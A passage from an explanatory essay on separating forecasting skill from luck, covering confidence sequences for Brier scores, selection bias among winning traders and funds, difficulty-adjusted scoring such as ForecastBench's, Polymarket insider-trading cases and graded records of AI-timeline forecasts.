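In the simplest version, each score difference must vary by a known amount. The trader's stated probability always differed from the market price by 0.05, so winning a bet instead of losing it always changed the Brier difference by 0.1. After *t* questions, the interval extends on either side of the average difference by

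0.05 × √((*t* + *r*) ln((*t* + *r*)/(0.0025*r*)))/*t*,

where 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate and *r* is a constant that the grader sets in advance to make the interval narrowest at a chosen length. With *r* = 5 and forty questions, the interval is the trader's average advantage of 0.001, plus or minus 0.024. An ordinary interval would be plus or minus 0.015. If the trader's probabilities were right, the expected advantage would be 0.0025 per question, and it would take about 3,700 questions to narrow the interval to plus or minus that much.

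Choe and Ramdas used a tighter version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, to compare FiveThirtyEight's baseball forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. Over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019, the betting odds had a better average Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. They also measured the evidence as the growth of a bettor's money, as Shafer recommends. A bet against the hypothesis that the odds were no better than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have multiplied the bettor's money by 2,979 over the ten seasons, which is very strong evidence of a tiny advantage.

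The main method requires bounded scores, and the log score is unbounded. Choe and Ramdas suggest either raising probabilities very close to zero to a small minimum, which means the score is no longer proper, or using a rescaled score devised by the statistician Robert Winkler.

Choe and Ramdas's main method assumes that each question resolves before the next forecast. Traders often have dozens of bets open at once, and one piece of news can settle several of them. Choe and Ramdas provide tests for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but say that constructing a confidence sequence for such forecasts remains difficult.

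## Correcting for having picked the winners

The tests so far assume the grader chose the record before seeing the results. More often, people look at a trader's history because the trader won. Suppose 1,000 traders with no skill each make forty bets like the hypothetical trader's, at fair prices. Each has a 2.6% chance of making $2,000 or more, so on average about 26 of them will. Those are the traders journalists interview and others copy. The luckiest of the thousand would typically make about $3,300.

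If all 1,000 traders had bought the same long shot, the average number making $2,000 would still be 26. But nineteen times in twenty hardly anyone would make that much, and one time in twenty about 500 people would, and they would all seem to have predicted the event.

The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence when there are more candidates. If 10,000 traders have no skill, the chance that at least one of them ever multiplies a bankroll by *K* is at most 10,000/*K*, by Ville's inequality. Keeping that chance at or below 5% therefore means requiring a factor of 200,000. The hypothetical trader reached a factor of 1.82. This standard also misses many skilled traders, since one with a true win rate of 55% on even-money bets would need about 2,400 independent bets to reach it.

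### Aldous's tournament paradox

In a large field, luck can also keep the best forecasters from winning. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament of 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. Each contestant had a fixed typical error. Someone with an error of 0.1 stated a probability 0.1 too high or too low on each question, at random. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

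In Aldous's simulations of two contestants, the more accurate one usually won. Someone with an error of 0.10 beat someone with an error of 0.15 in 78% of simulations, and someone with an error of 0.20 in 92%. Aldous then simulated a contest among 300 people with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

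The best few contestants state almost the same probabilities and get almost the same score, as if only one of them had entered. Less accurate contestants err in different directions. Most of them score worse, but in a large field a few happen to err towards the actual outcome on most questions.

The arithmetic is easiest when every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant with an error of *σ* scores 25 + 100*σ*² on average, with a standard deviation of 10*σ*. With good luck worth two standard deviations, the score is

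25 + 100*σ*² − 20*σ*,

which is lowest when *σ* is 0.1. In Aldous's field, that is the error of the 100th most accurate contestant. Small errors cost little because the penalty squares them, while the possible gain from luck grows in proportion to the error. A single contestant with an error of 0.1 usually loses to the perfect forecaster, but if ten of them enter, there is an 80% chance that at least one does better.

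More questions help the best forecasters. Over 400 questions, the same amount of luck favors an error of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

The result also depends on how accurate the best contestants are. When Aldous shifted the range of errors to 0.05–0.35, and then higher, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though they still won less often than most people would guess. If even the best forecasters often make large errors, their forecasts scatter too, so they also get lucky sometimes. Winning a tournament is therefore better evidence of skill when the questions are so hard that nobody gets close to the true probabilities.

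Aldous notes that the model unrealistically assumes contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a large field probably has fewer separate chances to be lucky than the model assumes.

MacKay splits a Brier score into the score expected from someone who knew the true probability, the effect of luck, and a penalty for the forecaster's error. On one question with a true probability of 50%, a forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds a penalty of 0.01, while luck moves the score by 0.1 in either direction. Over 100 such questions, the typical effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the penalty.

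MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if their average score beats the next person's by more than 0.02. In the two York tournaments that used the Brier score, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart. MacKay could rank the leading forecasters only to within three to five places either way.

The winner's margin has to be measured against the runner-up. Beating the market's Brier score by 0.02 is much less impressive for someone picked from a large field. If 300 people were as accurate as the market but typically differed from it by ten percentage points, about seven would by chance beat it by that much over 100 questions.

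### Exaggerating to win

As in the York tournaments, contests that reward only the top few also give people a reason to misstate their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

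Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest forecasting the single best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose holding a small lottery on each question, in which a better score gives a better chance of winning, and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest forecasting is the best strategy in this contest as long as forecasters see the questions as unrelated, and with enough questions the most accurate forecaster almost always wins.

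Some contestants do play to win. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. He modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used a simulation to measure how much exaggeration improves a forecaster's chance of finishing in the top three. The simulated forecaster knew the true distribution for each of five numerical questions and competed against 30 others. Answering honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% if the top three were picked at random. Distorting the answer to one question raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments of more than about ten questions, distorting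 a single answer helped much less.

A longer contest doesn't remove the incentive when many questions depend on the same thing. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Every question has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes if the coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and has an expected log score of −0.69 per question. Someone who bets on heads by always saying 2/3 expects −0.64 if the coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails. The average is −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's score. But if one rival bets on heads and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long enough contest.

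The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest said he had chosen his answers to maximize his chance of winning, taking into account how many rivals were making similar predictions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that forecasters can have reason to misreport even in larger contests, although in some conditions they report almost honestly. Someone who bases decisions on a contest winner's probabilities may therefore be relying on numbers the winner didn't believe.

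### Estimating how many winners were lucky

Investors have the same problem with mutual funds, since some of the thousands of managers are bound to beat the market by luck. Researchers measure a fund's skill by its alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the market and other common risks would have earned.

Kosowski, Timmermann, Wermers and White (2006) used a bootstrap to test funds for skill. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns to simulate funds with no skill but realistic noise, then resampled those returns many times to see how well the best funds would do through luck alone. The best real funds did better, and the researchers concluded that a substantial share of funds had skill. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used a similar method and found that few funds earned enough to cover their costs.

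Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, explain why the two studies disagreed. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, which lost the tendency of funds to do well or badly together. Fama and French resampled the same months for every fund, preserving this tendency, but they included funds with as few as eight months of data. A resample might draw even fewer months for a short-lived fund, which can produce extremely good results by chance and make the threshold for skill too high.

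Harvey and Liu tried both methods on simulated funds with no skill, using a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time. The first method gave false alarms 20% to 29% of the time, and the second 3% to 8%. After they corrected the second method, its estimate of skill fell between the two original estimates.

These bootstraps ask whether any fund has skill. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimate how many do. Suppose a share π₀ of all funds has zero alpha, and a two-sided test at level γ picks out the unusually good and unusually bad ones. Half of the false alarms will be on the good side, so lucky funds make up π₀γ/2 of the total. If *S* is the share of all funds that look significantly good, the share that is really skilled is

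*T* = *S* − π₀γ/2.

In their example, 75% of funds have zero alpha, and 5.6% of all funds have significantly positive estimated alphas in a two-sided test at the 10% level. Luck alone puts 5% of the zero-alpha funds in that group, which is 3.75% of all funds (0.75 × 0.05). The remaining 1.85% have real skill, so about two-thirds of the apparent winners were lucky.

We can estimate π₀, the share of funds with zero alpha, from the p-values. Zero-alpha funds have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while skilled and unskilled funds mostly have small ones. Nearly all the p-values above 0.6 therefore come from zero-alpha funds. That range covers 40% of the scale, so if 30% of funds fall in it, π₀ is about 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

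Barras and colleagues applied this to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006. After costs, they classed 75.4% as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled, and they couldn't distinguish the skilled share from zero. Before fund expenses, 9.6% had positive alpha.

The method can miss real skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with realistic noise and found that it classed 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha. Barras and colleagues also warn that their estimate of π₀ needs two-sided p-values. In a one-sided test for skill, worse-than-average funds have p-values close to 1, so the estimate counts too many of them as zero-alpha. The same would happen with Polymarket accounts, most of which lose money.

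A grader can also limit the share of lucky accounts on a list of winners. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method sorts *m* accounts by p-value, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and lists the first *k* accounts. If the accounts are independent, the share of lucky ones on the list is at most *q* on average. With 1,000 accounts and a *q* of 10%, the hypothetical trader, whose p-value is 0.026, would make the list only if about 255 accounts had done at least as well.

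This guarantee can fail when bets are related. Jia and Sun tested a stricter version, designed for related results, on synthetic data. The share of false discoveries was 0.4% to 0.6% when their test correctly allowed for the links between events, and 12.5% to 39.4% when it ignored them.

### Shrinking a score towards the average

Shrinkage starts from the fact that luck spreads people's results apart. If a fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, luck alone should make funds' average returns over *T* years vary by about σ/√*T*. The economist Cochrane points out in his notes on Fama and French's study that any extra variation between funds must come from skill.

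A grader can use this to estimate how much of a good result will last. Subtract the variance that luck would produce from the observed variance between forecasters, and divide the remainder by the observed variance. The result, *B*, is the share of the variation that comes from skill. The best estimate of a forecaster's true skill is then

group average + *B* × (forecaster's result − group average).

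Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports that the economist Bradford Cornell found about 92% of the variation in annual performance among 1,034 similar funds to be noise. *B* is therefore about 0.08, and we should expect a fund that beat the others by ten percentage points one year to beat them by less than one point the next.

For the hypothetical trader, suppose 100 of the 1,000 traders are skilled and the probabilities written down before each bet are correct for them. Their expected profit on forty bets is $490 each. The other 900 have no skill and an expected profit of zero, so the group average is $49. The variance is about 21,600 from skill and 597,000 from luck, which makes *B* 3.5%. For a trader who made $2,000, the estimated profit on the next forty bets is 49 + 0.035 × 1,951, or about $117.

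The likelihood ratio gives a lower figure because it relies less on the long shot. As shown earlier, it raises the chance that the trader is skilled from 10% to 17%, and 17% of $490 is about $80. Neither estimate needs a further correction if the grader picked the trader for doing well, because the makeup of the group already accounts for how often luck produces such a record. Both estimates depend on the grader knowing roughly how many traders are skilled.

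This fall from an exceptional result towards the average is called regression to the mean. It happens even when everyone's skill stays the same, so it doesn't mean that the winner has become careless or that others have caught up. We should likewise expect someone who had an unusually bad year to improve.

If skill is stable, the correlation between people's results in two equal periods also estimates *B*. It was 0.38 for the Brier scores that Atanasov and colleagues compared. People in the top 2% of a bell curve are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.38, they should average about 0.9 standard deviations above it the next season, which is still better than about four in five of the others.

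### Testing on a later period

The most direct check is to pick the winners using one period and score them on another. If luck produced the original results, the winners are no more likely than the other traders to do well in the second period. The table shows how the 1,000 traders did on a second set of forty bets at the same prices.

| | 900 unskilled traders | 100 skilled traders | All 1,000 |
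|---|---|---|---|
| Traders who made $2,000 or more the first time | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Those traders' average profit the second time | $0 | $490 | about $125 |
| Share of them who made any profit the second time | 41% | 66% | 47% |

The 31 winners would earn an average of about $125 on their next forty bets, after making at least $2,000 each on the first forty. The repeat rate also shows how many were skilled, as the 44% repeat rate did for Polymarket's "skilled winners". If a share *r* of the winners pass the second test, and the test passes a share *a* of unskilled people and *w* of skilled ones, the skilled share of the winners is

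(*r* − *a*)/(*w* − *a*).

Here that is (0.47 − 0.41)/(0.66 − 0.41), or about a quarter, which matches the 8 out of 31. With only 31 winners, though, the repeat rate could easily be nine points higher or lower by chance, so a real study would need far more winners.

Barras and colleagues ran a test of this kind on funds. At the start of each year from 1980 to 2006, they bought the funds that looked best, and were more selective in years when their method suggested that more of the winners were lucky. These portfolios earned an alpha of 1.45% a year, more than portfolios that simply held the previous top tenth of funds.

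Results from the later period correct for selection only if the grader didn't use them to choose how to pick traders. Someone who tries twenty ways of picking traders and reports the one that did best in the later period introduces the same selection bias again.

### Forecasters who kept winning

The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence agencies' forecasting competition. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams. A 2015 paper by the project's researchers, quoted by Aldous, found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year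 later. With a correlation of 0.38 between seasons, only about 11% would be.

Some of that persistence probably came from the elite teams, where members could share information and check one another's reasoning. The top 2% also had an incentive to distort their forecasts to get the title. Aldous thinks the project's belief that a good tournament result shows ability deserves scrutiny, and notes that if selection mattered less than the researchers assumed, training would deserve more of the credit.

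The project claimed that the superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that flaws in the scoring rule may have given the project an advantage of 10% to 20%, too little to change the result. Such a large lead over hundreds of questions is hard to explain by luck. But it is evidence about the group's combined forecast, and any one superforecaster may still have been lucky.

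The evidence from prediction markets is weaker. Jia and Sun looked for Polymarket accounts with a lasting advantage, which traders call "smart money". Among 1.54 million accounts, the top 1% took 89.2% of all profits, a larger share than Akey and colleagues found. Jia and Sun then followed 1,101 promising accounts from week to week. Accounts that made a profit one week had 2.63 times the odds of making one the next week, compared with accounts that didn't. For example, if an account without a profit had a 40% chance of making one the next week, an account with a profit would have about a 64% chance.

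Much of this pattern may come from inactive accounts. An account that doesn't trade makes nothing this week and probably nothing next week, which looks like persistence. In the full data, a model using past profits and trading activity predicted profitable weeks with a Brier score of 0.228, against 0.249 for a constant forecast. After Jia and Sun excluded weeks that followed a week of exactly zero profit, the best model scored 0.246 and the constant forecast 0.248, an improvement of less than 1%.

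Even that small improvement may not reflect skill. Of the accounts whose buying habits Jia and Sun could classify, two in five preferred high-priced contracts, and people who buy favorites at fair prices tend to have many profitable weeks in a row even without any edge.

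## Correcting for which questions a forecaster chose

People who buy favorites have many profitable weeks because of the contracts they pick. Similarly, a tournament forecaster who picks predictable questions gets a good Brier score. The questions can affect the score far more than the forecaster does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and found that differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%. Seven models are too few to measure the models' share precisely, but if each model had answered different questions, a ranking by average score would mostly have reflected the questions.

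### How the choice flatters a record

According to *An IRT forecasting model*, forecasters choose questions strategically, favoring subjects they know or think they know and events that look easy to predict. As a result, their average scores usually overstate their expertise.

Choosing easy questions does little to inflate a trader's profits, because a bet on a near-certain event pays very little. But a trader can still inflate them by choosing weak markets. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, following FiveThirtyEight's forecasts was far more profitable in thinly traded House races than in Senate races. A trader who sticks to thinly traded markets can show a high return without being able to beat the price in a busy one.

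Skipping questions can hide a forecaster's weaknesses. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's on economics and 0.02 worse on politics. If they answer equal numbers of both, they have no advantage on average, but if they skip politics, their advantage is 0.02. That figure is accurate for economics but doesn't measure how well they would forecast an election.

Choosing questions well can also be a skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) used a statistical model to estimate people's forecasting ability from which questions they chose as well as from their forecasts. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and the choices gave information about ability that the forecasts alone did not. Some of this may reflect diligence, since people who spend more time on a tournament can answer more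 questions and research each one better. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists another possible sign of skill, how often a forecaster skips questions that have no correct answer.

Much of a trader's job is choosing what to bet on. Finding three wrong prices among a thousand and betting only on those is difficult. Someone who copies the trades benefits from that choice and has no reason to correct for it, but the correction is needed when using the trader's record to judge their opinion on a question they didn't choose, such as when advanced AI will arrive.

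### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each answer 40 different questions. Some are easy questions, which the market prices at 10%, and one in ten of those events happens. The rest are even questions, which the market prices at 50%, and half of those happen.

Ada says 20% on every easy question and 60% on every even question. Ben copies the market on the easy questions. He says either 60% or 40% on each even question, and he is on the right side of 50% on 18 of the 30.

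| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered | 30 | 10 |
| Even questions answered | 10 | 30 |
| Brier score on easy questions | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Brier score on even questions | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score | 0.1400 | 0.2025 |
| Market's average on the same questions | 0.1300 | 0.2100 |
| Difference from the market | +0.0100 | −0.0075 |

Ben did better than Ada on both kinds of question, but his average is much worse because he answered more of the hard ones. Subtracting the market's score puts Ben ahead, but it doesn't show that he is skilled, since someone choosing sides by coin toss would have an 18% chance of getting at least 18 of the 30 even questions right.

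The simplest remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions they both answered. This usually discards most of the data. If Ada and Ben had each picked 40 questions at random from a list of 400, they would have about four in common.

### Comparing with the price or the crowd

The comparison should use the price at the moment of the forecast, as explained earlier. Where there is no market, a grader can use other people's forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, each from a different person. Because those forecasts came earlier, the baseline seldom reflects news that the forecaster lacked.

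According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the Metaculus peer score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the geometric mean of everyone else's. If the others all say 50%, a forecast of 60% earns 18 points if the event happens and loses 22 if it doesn't. The score adjusts for question difficulty, but forecasters can still gain by choosing questions where the other forecasters are weak, just as traders can gain by entering thin markets.

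Atanasov and Himmelstein describe another common method, the standardized Brier score. The grader subtracts the group's average score on a question from the forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing keeps a few surprising questions from dominating the total, but it makes the score improper.

Suppose half of a large group says 10% and the other half says 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing therefore makes squared errors count four times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports *r* wants to minimize

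0.2(1 − *r*)²/0.16 + 0.8*r*²/0.04,

which is lowest when *r* is about 6%. If the grader subtracts the group's average without dividing, the best report is 20% again.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and the other half come from data series such as stock prices. It began with ordinary Brier scores, which stopped being comparable once forecasters had answered different questions. It now uses a difficulty-adjusted score, whose formula for each question is

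adjusted Brier score = Brier score − *γ* + *γ̄*,

where *γ* is the difficulty of the question and *γ̄* is a reference level of difficulty, the same for everyone. For market questions, *γ* is the squared error of the market price. For Ada and Ben, the average difficulty of all 80 questions is 0.17, so Ada's adjusted score is 0.18 and Ben's is 0.1625.

The data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of the question's difficulty, the forecaster's ability and noise, and estimates all the difficulties and abilities at once. It can compare forecasters who have no questions in common. Suppose Dan beats Eve by 0.04 on one set of questions, and Fay beats Eve by 0.03 on another. Dan is then probably about 0.01 better than Fay. But if each gap has a standard error of 0.02, the standard error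 of Dan's lead over Fay is 0.028, nearly three times the estimated 0.01 difference. The comparison also assumes that Eve forecast equally well on both sets.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge this limitation in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two have no questions in common. Their relative ranking depends entirely on other models that link them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the data questions were new to the superforecasters, while developers now know the format and the data sources and can prepare their models. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but adjusting for difficulty can't remove an advantage from preparation.

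In March 2026, ForecastBench began reporting a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*S*), where *S* is the average adjusted score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 if the questions are of average difficulty, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Ada's index is 57.6 and Ben's is 59.7. Without the adjustment, Ada's would be 62.6 and Ben's would be 55.0.

*The copier line*, which reworks ForecastBench's public data, shows how much the superforecasters' score depends on a few questions. They had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data questions. The overall score gives the two categories equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each data question. On the market questions they beat the price by 0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6. By the same formula, someone who copied the price would get 72.3. In April 2026, Good Judgment had reported an index of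 80.3 for the superforecasters. Since they made their forecasts in 2024, the drop must have come from questions that resolved later or from changes to the adjustment.

Copying the market's forecast was enough to put GPT-4.5 ahead of the other language models on market questions in 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that when the prompt included that forecast, the model repeated it exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. Comparing a forecaster's predictions with the market price reveals this copying, as it would have for the runner-up in York.

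Item response theory, the method behind many standardized tests, estimates both how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein compare this with a math test, where a very easy problem distinguishes between two weak students but not between an average one and an excellent one. Similarly, a forecasting question that everyone gets nearly right does little to identify the best forecasters. These models need many people to answer each question, and they can still misjudge difficulty. If only specialists answer a question about Turkish monetary policy, their good scores may make it look easy, and they will get too little credit for it.

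### Questions left blank

A grader has to decide how to score the questions a forecaster skipped. One option is to use the market price as the forecast, which gives each skipped question a score of zero relative to the market.

Suppose the trader with the forty bets had looked at 200 markets and bet only on the 40 where they disagreed with the price. Scoring the other 160 at the market price leaves the total log-score advantage at 0.60, but the average falls from 0.015 to 0.003 per question. The total measures the evidence that the trader beats the market, and it doesn't change when the trader skips questions where they agree with the price. The average over all 200 measures how much the trader would add per question for someone who could already see the price.

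Filling in skipped questions with a 50% forecast penalizes skipping. On a question correctly priced at 10%, a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, while the price has an expected score of 0.09. Forecasters would then copy the price instead of skipping, so the grader would get more forecasts but no more information. Some studies set a minimum number of answers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* calculates some of its correlations only for people who answered at least ten questions in a season. A minimum excludes people with one lucky answer, but it also excludes specialists who answer rarely and well.

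### What traders earn money for

Even after a grader adjusts for which markets a forecaster chose, a profit may come from something other than foresight. Akey and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, and their results suggest that limit orders were one source of the winners' profits.

A trader can profit from limit orders without having an opinion about the event. If a trader makes both of the earlier offers, to buy at 34 cents and to sell at 40 cents, and other people accept both, the trader keeps 6 cents whatever happens. This is called providing liquidity, and it lets other people trade immediately.

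A grader can separate this income from foresight by splitting each profit at the midpoint between the two offers. If the trader buys at 34 cents and the event happens, 3 cents of the 66-cent profit come from buying below the midpoint of 37, and the other 63 cents come from the outcome. If the midpoints are fair, the outcome part averages zero over many bets for someone with no foresight. It is often negative for people who post limit orders, because better-informed traders are the most eager to accept a stale offer. The midpoint is a better baseline than the price paid for judging a trader's forecasts, though the price paid is still the right one for judging how much money they made.

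Traders can also predict the direction of a price correctly and still lose money. According to a summary of the study by Akey and colleagues, this happened to about one in five of the losing users it examined. Suppose a contract's midpoint rises from 55 to 59 cents. A trader who bought at the lowest offer to sell, 60 cents, and later sold at the highest offer to buy, 57 cents, lost 3 cents despite predicting the rise.

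Traders can also be accurate without being more profitable. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes a paper in which Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders did not earn more, usually because they bought after the price already reflected the news, in effect choosing easy questions. If prices are fair, a trader who buys at 97 cents is right 97% of the time and earns nothing on average.

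Sample selection alone can produce month-to-month persistence like that found by Akey and colleagues. In a hypothetical market, 800 bold traders win or lose $1,000 a month and 800 cautious traders win or lose $100, all by coin toss, so nobody has any skill. Bold traders close their accounts after any loss, and an analyst keeps only the accounts still open after two months. That leaves 200 bold traders, who all won twice, and all 800 cautious ones. Of the 600 remaining accounts that won in the first month, 400 (67%) won again in the second, compared with 200 (50%) of the 400 that lost in the first.

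### Inside information

Inside information can produce very good forecasts that aren't evidence of the trader's judgment. On April 23, 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the operation that captured Maduro before dawn on January 3. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account around December 26, 2025, made about thirteen bets, staked about $33,034 and made $409,881.

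He bet only on Yes, in markets about whether US forces would enter Venezuela, whether Maduro would lose power and similar questions, all with a deadline of January 31. These bets form one event cluster. If we treat the $33,034 as his whole bankroll, he multiplied it by 13.4. By Ville's inequality, a bettor at fair prices has at most a 7.5% chance of doing that. This is fairly strong evidence against luck, but it could reflect either good judgment or access to secret plans.

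Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the trial opened on December 8, 2026. ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Van Dyke used no nonpublic information and placed the bets before anyone had ordered Maduro's capture. If the prosecutors are right, his profit is not evidence of forecasting ability. If the defense is right, he made one very good forecast on a subject he knew unusually well. In either case, his profit would not be a reason to rely on his forecast of an election.

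In the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer trading as "AlphaRaccoon", used confidential company data to bet on Google-related markets between October and December 2025. They say he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that one of his bets was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, which most traders thought almost impossible. Spagnuolo did not respond to OPB's request for comment.

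His return was about 44% of the money at risk, less than the 50% return of the hypothetical trader, who may have had only luck. A grader therefore can't tell from the size of a return whether someone had inside information. Graders learn more by asking whether anyone could already have known the answer. A company knows its own search rankings before it publishes them, and some of its employees know when it plans to release a product. An AI company's employee who bets correctly on ten release dates has shown access to a schedule, not an ability to forecast when AI will match human researchers, a date that is on no company's schedule.

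Researchers have tried to find insiders from trading data alone. Nechepurenko describes a screen by Mitts and Ofir that combines bet size, profitability, timing and how one-sided the bets are. Mitts and Ofir applied it to more than 210,000 account-market pairs and estimated $143 million in anomalous profits. Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that traded mostly on a single event and showed other warning signs, such as being newly opened and becoming inactive after the event. They did not report how many were insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 78,496 long-shot bets and identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets (*Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, 2026).

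Nechepurenko's own measure applies to a market instead of an account. It is the share of the price's total move that happened before the news became public:

(price when the news broke − opening price)/(final price − opening price).

If a contract opens at 10 cents, is at 40 cents when the news breaks, and pays $1, the score is 0.30/0.90, or one third. Good forecasters and insiders can both push the price up early, so a high score is a reason to look at who was buying.

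Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain their profits.

### Profits on AI shares

Making money on AI shares doesn't show that an investor is right about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, though people may take their views on timelines more seriously because of it. A chip maker's shares rise when investors expect it to sell more chips at good prices, which could happen whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2045 or never.

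Such a profit is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose chip shares had a 70% chance of doubling if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrives later. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so someone who started with a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 should move to 37.5% after the shares double. This modest change applies to everyone who saw the share price, whether or not they owned the shares. The profit is not evidence that the owner is better at forecasting AGI than anyone else.

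Owning many AI companies adds little evidence of an investor's skill, because their shares tend to rise and fall together. An investor who beat the whole stock market, the usual baseline, by buying chip makers may have made one good decision, to buy that industry. To show skill at choosing companies, they need to beat a fund that holds the whole industry.

A contract that pays $1 if a stated AI milestone happens before a fixed date is a much more direct test of a timeline. But ten such contracts with different deadlines for the same milestone would still be a single event cluster.

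## What the graded records of AI forecasters show

The fullest records of AI forecasters come from tournaments and surveys, where people wrote down probabilities, test scores or dates and someone later checked them. In several cases, the forecasters checked their own predictions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned progress on AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

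| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the four outcomes two and a half times as much probability. These outcomes are closely related because they all depend on how fast language models improved. The next section works out how much this gap should shift our trust from one group to the other.

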